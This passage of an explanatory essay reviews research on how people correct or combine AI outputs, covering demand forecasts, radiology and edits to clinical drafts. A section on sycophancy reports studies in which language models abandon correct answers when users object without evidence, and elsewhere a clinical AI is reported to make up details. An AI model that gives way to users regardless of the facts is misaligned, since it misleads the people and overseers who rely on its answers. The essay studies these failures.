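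The other, by Dargnies and colleagues, asked 744 workers and 754 managers about algorithms for hiring. Transparency had little effect on their preferences, but telling managers how well they themselves had done at hiring raised the share who delegated to the algorithm from 34% to 50%. So transparency may help people decide when to depart from an algorithm even if it does little to make them more willing to use one in general. This reading is tentative, because hiring and demand prediction are different tasks.

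There is also some evidence that a lack of trust isn't the main cause of the trouble. In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and Moehring found that people responded too little to AI predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they had too little confidence in the AI. Praising the AI would address only their low confidence in it, which was the smaller cause.

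### Treating different cases alike

*Warnings and Endorsements*, a follow-up by DiSorbo, Ferreira, Balakrishnan and Tong, found a similar failure that doesn't involve the person's special knowledge. An algorithm may predict well on cases like those in its training data but badly on outliers, which are unlike them. Suppose a sales model has learned from shops of 100 to 500 square metres. Its forecast for a shop of 300 probably needs little correction, while its forecast for a shop of 2,000 may need a lot.

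Participants made corrections that were too similar for ordinary cases and outliers. Those who faced a mixture of the two were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who faced only one kind. People could evidently find a reasonable size of correction when every case called for roughly the same one, but struggled when they had to switch between sizes.

The researchers then added a warning for cases whose features were outliers and an endorsement for cases whose features were ordinary. The warning reduced the distance from the best possible prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and both together by 49%. The messages still worked on cases just outside the range of the training data, where it is less obvious which message should appear. These percentages aren't comparable with the 25% and 34% from the earlier experiments, because distance from the best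 possible prediction excludes unavoidable error.

Professionals make related mistakes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists who had AI assistance with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two.

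To see why overlap matters, suppose one patient in five has a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds of disease are 1 to 4. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise them to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. If the AI then flags the patient because of the same shadow, the flag adds no new evidence. But a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence of the same strength multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 4, or 80%.

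Giving the AI less weight happens to reduce this error, but it does harm when the AI has picked up something the radiologist missed. A radiologist who doesn't know what the AI responded to can't tell which situation they are in. The planner has the same problem in the second week, with the sales history in place of the shadow.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) repeated that conclusion. The demand experiments don't support a conclusion that strong. People in those experiments kept the final say, and simple information made them noticeably better at using it.

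In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested changing the model instead, by training AI tools to concentrate on information that people aren't already using. The person could then correctly treat the AI's output as separate evidence. However, a model trained this way may be less accurate on its own, which matters if the person is often absent or careless.

### How much to tell people

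Feature transparency is easiest when a model has a dozen named inputs. A model that classifies photographs has only pixels as inputs, and listing them wouldn't be useful. One substitute is to tell people where the model does well and badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 participants on fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. They found that describing an AI's performance on particular groups of cases can raise the joint accuracy of person and AI.

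Knowing a model's typical errors helps a reviewer in a different way from knowing what information the model received. A reviewer who knows that a model often confuses two species of gull knows which cases to check more carefully, but not whether the model has already taken the bird's location into account. For a language model that answers from a set of documents, a designer could plausibly offer both a list of the documents it received and a note on the kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The demand experiments don't test that combination.

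Giving a person more facts about a case isn't necessarily better. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that picks out facts for a person to consider but makes no prediction. In a test with simulated readers and data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home worked better than revealing all 43 features other than the price.

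More facts can make a reader's estimate worse because some facts mislead. If a home with an expensive kitchen is cheap for other reasons, mentioning the kitchen pushes the reader's price estimate in the wrong direction. Guo and Spiess also show that a selection of facts designed for readers who ask why the algorithm chose them can work arbitrarily badly for readers who take them at face value. Their algorithm reveals facts about the case, whereas feature transparency reveals facts about the model, so the result is only a reason not to assume that all true information is worth displaying.

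### How far the results carry

The participants in the demand experiments were online recruits predicting demand for products they had no experience with. A planner with ten years in the job may already know which data the software uses, so a line listing its inputs might change little. Experience alone probably doesn't solve the problem, given the radiologists' results.

The task was also synthetic. The researchers created the link between features and demand, so the private information was real and had a definite value. At work, a planner first has to decide whether a rumour contains any real information. Feature transparency could backfire, since a planner who learns that the model doesn't use rumours has an excuse to act on one. This kind of experiment also doesn't show whether people would look for private information, which is a large part of what companies want from planners.

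The assumption that the algorithm uses its data optimally probably matters most, because it guarantees that any change made for a reason other than private information is a mistake. Real models often don't use their data optimally. If the model in the second week reacted too slowly to rising sales and the best forecast were 130, the planner who typed 120 would miss by 10. A planner who had learned to change the forecast only for private information would leave it at 100 and miss by 30.

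Averaging works reasonably well when two forecasters use the same data and make independent errors. If each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 20 units, the errors of their average have a standard deviation of about 14. People have probably had plenty of practice with such advisers. Naive advice weighting goes wrong when the adviser already uses all the useful information in the shared data, and a designer would have to show that a particular model does this before telling people to defer to it.

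People can also base overrides on flaws in the model's output. In Wang and colleagues' field experiment on loan applications, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also describes, evaluators added more value when they treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to overrule it. These inconsistencies are not private information in the sense used here, so someone trained to override the model only because of outside facts might accept the output despite them.

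A fall in error of 25% or 34% also doesn't establish complementarity, because the joint error can still be larger than the model's own.

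## Letting people edit or redirect a written draft

A written draft can be changed in more ways than a forecast, where a planner has only one number to correct. A doctor reviewing a letter drafted by a language model can fix a fact, cut a sentence, soften a warning or discard the draft. The doctor might edit the draft directly, which is called free-form editing, or tell the model what to change and let it write a new version. Giving instructions seems to restrict the doctor more, because the model writes every word of the result.

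### Typing and instructing compared

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with writing from scratch. Nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital answered 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery. For some questions, the doctor started with an empty box. For others, the doctor could type directly into a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the rest, the draft was locked, and the doctor typed instructions into a separate box. The model then produced a revision with its changes highlighted.

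Each method produced one answer to every question, for a total of 432 answers. Two other doctors rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm without knowing which method had produced it.

| | Writing from scratch | Typing into the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the doctors changed | No draft | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
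| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | No draft | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The raters judged answers from both draft methods to be more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than answers the doctors wrote alone. Instructing did slightly better than typing, but only the difference in harm was statistically significant.

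These scores mostly measure GPT-4o, since the doctors left about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged when they could type changes and about two-thirds when they could give instructions. Nobody rated the original drafts separately, so the study can't show whether the doctors' changes improved them.

The drafts saved time mainly because so many went out unchanged. The averages imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft in the typing condition and about 25 seconds in the instructing condition. Changing a draft by instruction took 85 seconds, longer than writing an answer from scratch. Doctors gave an average of 2.6 instructions per changed draft, and two answers took seven. On these figures, instructing would take longer overall than writing from scratch if more than about 45% of drafts needed a change. However, the doctors were new to instructing and might have become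 faster with practice.

Across both methods, the researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. Most deletions only shortened the answer. Some of the corrections were important. One draft included an instruction not to eat for six hours before surgery. That suits a general anaesthetic, but surgeons usually do cataract operations under a local one, for which two hours is enough. Other edits adapted the answer to India, for example by changing dollars to rupees. The researchers hadn't told GPT-4o where the patients lived, and adding that to the prompt would probably have made some of these edits unnecessary.

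Typing and instructing caused different problems. Nine of the typed answers, from six doctors, contained informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation, and none of the instructed ones did. But the model misread instructions five times, once deleting the second sentence when a doctor had asked it to remove the third. The highlighting helped doctors catch these mistakes.

Another draft wrongly told patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye. A doctor who edited the text directly changed it to say that some steps do use needles. A doctor who gave the model instructions told it to remove the first sentence, which deleted the false answer but didn't supply the true one. This doctor could have asked for a correction instead, since the instruction box would have accepted either request.

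The instruction box restricted the doctors very little and didn't keep bad changes out. When they disagreed with a whole draft, some typed a complete replacement as an instruction. In this study, the box mostly helped by making editing more convenient. Three doctors who did a session on their phones all preferred instructing because they didn't have to move a cursor around a small screen.

### Advice the doctors left in

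One of the doctors saw a draft that told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. He would have said two weeks, but he left it alone because it was "not completely wrong". Other doctors also reported skipping such changes.

The hospital might not mind. One doctor pointed out that it would want all its surgeons to give the same advice. But when a reviewer leaves a draft unchanged, or a bail judge accepts a recommendation, that doesn't prove they agreed with it.

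*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to messages that patients had sent to an American hospital. Drafts from three small models with no special training or guidance contained, on average, 26% of what the clinician wrote, and the clinician could have kept only 7% of the draft. To end up with their own reply, clinicians would have had to delete nearly all of the draft and write most of the reply themselves.

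A draft can be good without matching what a particular clinician would have said, and clinicians also differ from each other. A more useful finding is that the drafts were especially weak at asking patients for further information. A reviewer may find that hard to notice, because the question the patient most needs to answer can be missing even if every sentence is correct.

### Edits that didn't improve the notes

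In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at Google tested whether physicians' edits improve an AI system's medical notes. The system, g-AMIE, interviews patients by text but must not give them individual medical advice. It then writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews everything, can edit any section, and decides whether to send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

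Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. For comparison, they repeated each scenario with less experienced physicians and with nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who worked under the same ban on giving advice. The reviewers were 20 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, who did not know whether a person or g-AMIE had conducted the interview. A separate group of 19 physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

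The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They edited a lot, and said they had a clinically significant reason to change the plan in half of the scenarios. But the independent raters found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans. They judged that edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnosis in about 12 scenarios in one human group and about 10 in the other.

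This may be partly because g-AMIE left less to fix. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the less experienced physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. When a first answer is usually right, a change is more likely to make it worse. The reviewers also had almost no information that g-AMIE lacked. They read the interview it had conducted and couldn't contact the patient to ask more questions, though several said they wanted to.

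The edits also had purposes that a rating of the diagnosis wouldn't capture. Reviewers shortened g-AMIE's notes, often by removing its justification for the diagnosis. They added tests, warnings and referrals to more urgent care, and took out details that g-AMIE had made up. In interviews, they described tailoring the text to patients, other clinicians and billing departments. Nobody had told them what kind of clinic to imagine, so a reviewer and a rater could easily have had different readers in mind.

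Vedadi and colleagues report that some of the edits were useful. For example, reviewers consistently corrected the made-up details, and edits improved the recommendations for follow-up, though they tended to make the choice of tests worse. Free editing allowed all of these changes at once, so a hospital that wanted to keep the useful edits and discourage the others would first have to work out which were which.

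### Facts the model never had

A November 2026 analysis tries to sort edits in this way. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical encounters in which an AI product had listened to the conversation and drafted a note for the clinician to edit. They broke each revision into the smallest changes that served a single purpose, then classified the changes in three ways:

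- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes the medical content, for example by fixing an error, adding something the draft left out, cutting something inessential or making a statement more or less certain. Turning paragraphs into bullet points is non-clinical.
- **Grounded or ungrounded.** The material the model received explains a grounded edit, such as adding a drug that the patient mentioned and the draft omitted. Nothing in that material explains an ungrounded one.
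- **Global or personal.** A global edit would improve the note for most clinicians, while a personal one reflects an individual's taste.

An ungrounded edit may be correct, because it can rest on private information, such as a lab result that arrived after the conversation ended. But it can also rest on a guess or a habit.

Jeong and colleagues estimate that 45.6% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. The share of individual edits that were ungrounded could be much lower. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked a random 20 of those and confirmed 80% (0.57 × 0.80 = 0.456). Because the check was so small, the true figure could differ from the estimate by chance alone, ranging from about a third to a half. The estimate also leaves out any cases the language model failed to flag.

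These edits cause trouble when a company uses them to train the next version of its model. Suppose a laboratory phones a doctor to say that a patient's potassium is 5.9, and the doctor adds this to the note. In training, the model receives the recorded conversation as its input and the edited note as the correct output. The conversation doesn't include the 5.9 figure, but the model can learn that notes like this one contain a potassium reading. For the next patient, it may then write a plausible number that no laboratory measured.

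The researchers tested this on hospital discharge summaries. Real edits are confidential, so they had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, revise the drafts to match summaries that clinicians had written. They then trained three small models on the results. After training, the models included more of what clinicians would have, but they also made more unsupported statements. Their accuracy scores, on a five-point scale, fell from 3.39 to 1.94, from 2.92 to 1.95 and from 2.32 to 2.14.

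Undoing the ungrounded edits before training preserved much of the benefit and largely avoided the damage. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten patients found the same pattern. For eight patients, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. When training used only the grounded edits, the new summary was at least as well supported as the original model's for nine patients.

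Sorting the edits afterwards is error-prone, however. On one model's drafts, the software agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether an edit was grounded. It matched them on only 13 of 25 edits when deciding whether a change was global or personal, which is about chance level. The clinicians were unanimous on only 16 of those 25. The person who made the edit presumably knows the reason, but a free-form editor has no place to record it.

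### Objecting without evidence

A model can follow an instruction to delete a sentence without deciding whether the person is right, but it has to decide that when the person raises an objection such as "Are you sure?" Researchers call it sycophancy when a model sides with a user regardless of the facts. Sycophancy is a problem for oversight because a reviewer's mistaken doubt can lead the model to make a correct draft wrong.

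Models often abandon correct answers when challenged. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that objections turned roughly 40–45% of two small models' correct answers into wrong ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that publicly released models, when asked "Are you sure?", abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely. They also abandoned between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly, depending on the model. Versions from before the models were trained to be assistants mostly kept their answers.

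But an objection can also make a model find a real mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often four small models corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones on multiple-choice questions after being told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results depended heavily on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), one model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. Its overall accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points with the shorter limit, a change small enough to be chance, and rose by 5.7 points with the longer one.

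Lee gives a rule for when objecting helps. Let a be the share of answers that were right to begin with, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after an objection, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × c − a × k,

which is positive only when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or about 76%. The model started at 66%, so objections helped. A model that is right 95% of the time would have to correct its wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones. Routine challenges therefore become riskier as models improve, unless the models also get better at standing by correct answers.

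Lee's experiment challenged every answer, whereas a competent reviewer would challenge mostly the doubtful ones. If only 40% of the answers a reviewer objects to are right, then with Qwen3-4B's rates, objecting would raise accuracy on those answers by about 20 points. So the value of letting people object depends partly on whether they can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

*Not One Belief* (2026) is less encouraging. It finds that challenges with no supporting argument lead models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. The results may differ from the other evidence because the questions were different. A model can rework a calculation, but more reasoning won't help much if it lacks a fact such as someone's birth date.

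The most thorough of these experiments, reported in Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), covers eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang and Zhang replayed the same conversations with and without the user's objection, so they could subtract the changes a model would have made anyway. They found that the models that gave way to a stated opinion were often not the ones that gave way to a bare challenge. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge added 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

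On arithmetic problems, the researchers could also check whether a change was an improvement. When a user objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually worked through the problem again, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any new work, and when a user asserted the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Both models ran without the extended reasoning that many products now use, so they may do better in practice. Still, a designer can't tell just from how often a model changes its answer whether it is usefully rechecking its work or only giving in to the user.

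Newer systems still have this problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic under an ordinary prompt. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but also made most of them more likely to treat users coldly or paternalistically. A similar instruction didn't help Lee's Qwen3-4B, which gave way about as often when told not to change its answer without a reason.

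### Giving the model a reason

Models respond differently to evidence than to objections, though the difference is smaller than a designer might hope. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers. When the user gave them a reference note with relevant evidence, they corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers.

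The researchers then presented the same notes as the user's belief, starting them with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note". The correction rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points, so the models evidently responded to the label as well as the content.

Those notes supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would also have done well. Bad reasons can also be persuasive. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a wrong suggestion with a plausible justification cut models' performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models corrected more of their mistakes when a user's rebuttal included its full reasoning. But a casual, confident rebuttal persuaded them 84.5% of the time and led to both good and bad changes.

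Training a model to be more stubborn can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained one model to hold its ground on fact-checking questions. The rate at which it gave way to unsupported objections fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting mistakes when given a reference note also fell, by 54 points. Training on both skills at once helped, though every model still had at least one set of questions on which the two didn't improve together.

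### A form with separate fields

A designer could instead ask people to sort their comments into three fields before the model sees them, with one for facts the model didn't have, one for corrections to the draft, and one for requests about style. None of these studies tested such a form, although researchers have tried a numerical equivalent of the missing-facts field. The form's likely benefits and drawbacks are therefore inferred from the experiments on editing and objections.

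The clearest gain would be a better record. If the doctor enters the potassium reading as a missing fact, the company can add it to the model's input before training on the finished note. The input then supports the edit, so the model learns to use a reading it was given. The hospital would also learn which facts reviewers repeatedly supply, and could connect the system to wherever those facts are stored.

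The corrections field could prompt the doctor to identify the wrong sentence and give evidence that it is wrong. A doctor with a good reason would then give the model information it could use to correct the draft. If the doctor had only a suspicion, the software could have the model recheck the passage, with room for a full reply, and show both versions. That would make it harder for an unsupported objection to change the draft unnoticed.

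A style field would probably get the most use, since deletions were the most common edits in the cataract study. A doctor could ask for two sentences instead of six, and the software could save that preference. But shortening a draft could remove the warning about when a patient should seek urgent help, so the software would need to show what it had cut.

The form would slow doctors down. Doctors who changed a draft by instruction already took longer than those who wrote an answer from scratch, and choosing a field adds another decision. Some would leave more of the drafts unchanged as a result, including advice they wouldn't have given themselves. A hospital could test for this by planting errors in some practice drafts and comparing how many errors doctors fix with the form and with an ordinary text box.

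People would also disagree about where to enter things. The two-hour fasting rule is both a correction to the draft and a fact about local practice that the model may not have had. Statements entered under "missing facts" can also be wrong. This is dangerous if the software passes them on as reference notes, because the model may well give them more weight than it would give the same person's opinion. Asking for a source, such as a test result or a phone call, would at least give someone else a way to check them.

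Some good edits wouldn't fit a form with only these three fields. A doctor may know that a patient is frightened and that the whole letter needs a different approach, or may be able to write a better letter, but the form would make the doctor describe the letter piece by piece. Adding a box for a complete rewrite would solve this but bring back free-form editing, and the designer would have to watch how often people used the box to avoid the other fields.

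## Asking only for the adjustment the model could not make

A field for missing facts has a numerical counterpart. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* that software should ask for the private information adjustment instead of the direct forecast. For the planner, the questions might read:

- Direct forecast: "How many units will we sell next week?"
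- Private information adjustment: "The model uses past sales, price and season. How many units should it add or subtract for anything else you know?"

A planner who knows about the 40-unit promotion would answer 140 to the direct question and +40 to the adjustment question.

Whichever question the planner answers, a statistical rule produces the final forecast, weighting the answer alongside other inputs according to past cases. In the experiments on naive advice weighting, by contrast, people entered the final number themselves. A planner's answer can improve the rule's forecast even if the planner forecasts worse than the model, because the rule can give the answer a small weight. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* lists this kind of "mechanical combination" among the older ways of joining human and statistical forecasts, alongside voluntary adjustment.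 Ibrahim, Kim and Tong suggested changing the input to the rule.

### Why the software can't just subtract

The choice of question may seem unimportant because the software can calculate the planner's adjustment by subtraction. If the model forecasts 100 and the planner answers 140, the adjustment is 40.

Subtracting the model's forecast from the planner's isolates the promotion's effect only if both forecasts start from the same estimate based on sales history. Suppose the model forecasts 100, but the planner thinks the history alone points to 115, adds 40 for the promotion and answers 155. The difference is 55, and the software can't separate out the 15 that comes from misreading the history. If the software asks only for the adjustment, the planner's answer doesn't need to include their view of the sales history.

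Software can undo some misreadings if the planner makes them consistently. Suppose the planner always raises the forecast by half of last week's increase in sales, and last week's increase was 30. The software has the sales figures too, so after enough weeks a statistical rule can learn the habit, subtract the 15 and recover the 40. But if the planner adds 5 after one such increase and 25 after another, for no particular reason, the data wouldn't show how much to subtract this time.

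Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that, in their models, the two questions lead to equally accurate predictions when the forecaster is perfectly consistent. When the forecaster makes random errors, the adjustment question leads to more accurate ones.

### How much error each answer leaves

A simplified model shows how large the difference can be. It is an illustration, not the model in Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's paper. Suppose that the outcome is the model's forecast plus a private part, which only the planner knows anything about. Three variances describe the situation:

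- P is the variance of the private part, which averages zero. If it typically moves sales by about 10 units in either direction, P is 100.
- U is the variance of the planner's random error in reading the public data.
- V is the variance of the planner's random error in judging the private part.

The two errors are unrelated to each other and to the private part. Once the software has subtracted the model's forecast from the planner's direct forecast, what remains is

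private part + error in reading the public data + error in judging the private part.

The adjustment contains only

private part + error in judging the private part.

Each is the private part plus some noise. Write N for the variance of the noise, which is U + V for the direct forecast and V for the adjustment. The software multiplies what it has by a weight k and adds the result to the model's forecast. It therefore loses a share 1 − k of the private part and lets in a share k of the noise, so the average squared error is

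(1 − k)²P + k²N.

This is smallest when k = P/(P + N). Putting that weight back into the formula gives PN/(P + N), so the error left is

P(U + V)/(P + U + V) after a direct forecast, and

PV/(P + V) after an adjustment.

If P is 100, U is 100 and V is 25, the model alone has an average squared error of 100. Using the direct forecast at its best weight, 0.44, lowers that error to about 56. Using the adjustment at its best weight, 0.8, lowers it to 20. In units of sales, the typical miss is 10 for the model alone, about 7.5 with the direct forecast and about 4.5 with the adjustment.

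Subtracting one formula from the other gives the advantage of the adjustment:

P²U / ((P + V)(P + U + V)).

It is zero when U is zero, increases with U and decreases with V. A few values, all with P at 100, show how much this matters.

| Error variance, public part (U) | Error variance, private part (V) | Error left after a direct forecast | Error left after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
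| 100 | 25 | 56 | 20 |
| 400 | 25 | 81 | 20 |
| 100 | 400 | 83 | 80 |

The planner in the last row knows about promotions but has little idea how much they affect sales, so asking only for the adjustment barely helps. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong derive the same pattern from their own models, in which the advantage of asking only for the adjustment increases with random error in using public information and decreases with random error in using private information.

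However, the illustration makes two assumptions that favor the adjustment question. The first is that people can keep their reading of the sales history entirely out of their answer. If half of each misreading gets in, the noise variance rises from 25 to 50 and the remaining error from 20 to 33, which is still well below 56. The second is that people judge the private part equally well under both questions, although planners may find "how much should the model add?" a stranger question than "how much will we sell?". The adjustment would lose its advantage only if its noise variance reached 125, which means a typical error of about 11 units instead of 5.

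Like the theory of naive advice weighting, the illustration assumes that the model makes the best use of the public data. If it doesn't, the planner can correct for this in a direct forecast, but the adjustment question excludes that correction. A designer who suspects such flaws could ask for both numbers, though that would take more of the planner's time.

### Evidence from experiments and from surgery

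Ibrahim, Kim and Tong tested their predictions in controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results supported their predictions about both the advantage of the adjustment question and how the two kinds of random error affect it. The experiments are good evidence about the mechanism but, like the demand experiments, weaker evidence about planners at work.

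The researchers published replication files, but later work has mostly tested related ideas. The closest is the third experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, which taught people to deviate from an algorithm only in response to private information. Those participants still made the final prediction, but their improvement suggests that people can separate what they alone know from their general view of the case when prompted, which the adjustment question requires them to do.

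Professionals often have private information worth collecting. In Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment, radiologists did better when they received contextual information that the AI lacked, but giving them the AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average. In the stocking study in FM magazine, managers' judgement was likewise more valuable when they overrode the model because of something outside its historical data. The radiologists had trouble combining their own information with the AI's. A statistical rule would do that for them, though the experiment didn't test one.

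Surgery suits such a rule because hospitals need to know how long each operation will take to schedule operating rooms, and a surgeon may know something about a patient that the scheduling data omit. *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019), an earlier study by Ibrahim and Kim, used one hospital's data to compare three families of models, which predicted the length of operations from physicians' forecasts, from data alone, and from both. The models that used both performed best, so the physicians' forecasts contained information that the data didn't.

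The physicians directly forecast how long the operation would take, so the comparison doesn't show whether asking them for adjustments would have drawn out more information. Simple corrections to the physicians' forecasts worked about as well as the combined models. A correction could be as simple as adding 15 minutes for a surgeon whose estimates run 15 minutes short. A hospital with good surgeons and poor data might reasonably start with such corrections and decide later whether to ask for forecasts or adjustments.

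### Fitting the rule from past cases

The weights in the illustration came from variances that no designer knows in advance. In practice, the designer estimates the weight from past cases, using the model's forecast, the person's adjustment and the outcome. The simplest method fits a straight line:

outcome − model's forecast = c + b × adjustment.

The coefficient b is the covariance between the adjustments and the model's shortfalls, divided by the variance of the adjustments. The constant c is the average shortfall minus b times the average adjustment. For the next case, the software adds c + b × adjustment to the model's forecast.

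Suppose two planners each adjust the same model's forecasts for five weeks.

| Week | Actual sales minus model's forecast | Planner 1's adjustment | Planner 2's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 22 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 28 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 41 | 80 | 60 |

Planner 1 knows which weeks will be good but roughly doubles the effect. Adding these adjustments in full gives an average miss of 20.4 units, slightly worse than the model's own 20. The fitted line has b = 0.5 and c = 0. Halving the adjustments brings the average miss down to 1.6 units. (That figure is flattering, since it comes from the same five weeks that set the weight.)

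Planner 2 entered the same five numbers in a different order, and in that order they are unrelated to what happened. The line has b = 0 and c = 20, so the software ignores Planner 2's numbers and adds 20 to every forecast, because the model's forecasts were on average 20 units too low over these weeks.

A constant bias is just as easy to remove. If someone's adjustments are always 10 units too high and otherwise right, b is 1 and c is −10. If b is negative, the person's adjustments have tended to point the wrong way, and the software would turn an adjustment of +40 into a cut. A negative b is more often due to chance in a small sample than to consistently backward judgement, so it seems safer to set b to zero.

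Small samples make the weights hard to estimate. Suppose a planner's adjustments should get a weight of 0.8, as in the illustration, and sales also vary unpredictably by about 20 units. After 25 cases, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.37, which is barely small enough to tell this planner from a useless one. After 100 cases, the standard error is about 0.18. A company with new planners could start with one weight for the whole team and move towards individual weights as the records build up.

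A single weight per person can also be too crude. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at choosing the direction of an adjustment and at sizing downward adjustments, but bad at sizing upward ones. A rule could allow for this with separate values of b, perhaps keeping downward adjustments nearly whole and shrinking upward ones. The researchers used the same pattern to design a method that involves planners as little as possible. It performed about as well as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it was 38% more efficient in planning time. But in Fildes and Goodwin's older data, upward changes often went in the wrong direction, so a company should check its own records before relying on its planners even for direction.

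The weight can also depend on the case. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) fits a separate line within each group of cases that look alike to the models, as in the chest X-ray study. Where the person's predictions are unrelated to the outcome, the weight falls to zero. A doctor's predictions could therefore get a large weight for one group of patients and none for another, and the groups could be drawn up without asking doctors where they feel confident. The person gives whole predictions, as in a direct forecast. The researchers note that the method also extends beyond straight lines, and that free-form clinical notes may contain information missing from tabular records.

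Past cases can also show how uncertain demand is, which a company needs to know when ordering stock. *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms* introduces a method called FIND, which uses a manager's earlier forecasts to turn a new point estimate into a range of possible demands and their probabilities. In a rough version, the software would look up ten earlier weeks in which the manager forecast demand of about 140. If demand was 150 or less in nine of them, an order of 150 would cover demand about 90% of the time. In eight experiments, FIND beat every other ordering method tested over a broad range of conditions. It worked equally well in the four experiments that conveyed the manager's private information through images, colours and tones instead of numbers. This matters for the adjustment question because much of what an experienced person knows isn't numerical.

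For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a form could ask the doctor how many times as common a symptom is in people with the disease as in people without it. Software could then multiply the odds of disease by that number, as in the X-ray example, provided that the symptom doesn't overlap with anything the AI system has already counted. The forecasting experiments don't test whether doctors can estimate that number well.

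People may also change their answers once they know about the rule. If Planner 1 finds out that the software halves every adjustment, the obvious way to get the right forecast for a 40-unit promotion is to enter 80. The designer then has to fit the line again, and it will be harder to learn from a planner who is trying to outguess last month's weight than from one who reports a best estimate.

### Counting the holiday twice

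Asking a planner only for an adjustment can lead to the same effect being counted twice. Suppose a model forecasts 110 units for a week with a public holiday, made up of 100 for an ordinary week and 10 for the holiday. The planner also thinks the holiday is worth 10 units but doesn't know that the model includes it, and so enters +10. If the software adds this in full, the forecast becomes 120, which is 10 units too high.

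The direct question would have worked better here, because the planner would have answered 110, the same as the model, and the software would have changed nothing. A person can give a good direct forecast without knowing anything about the model, but to give a good adjustment they need an accurate idea of what the model has already taken into account.

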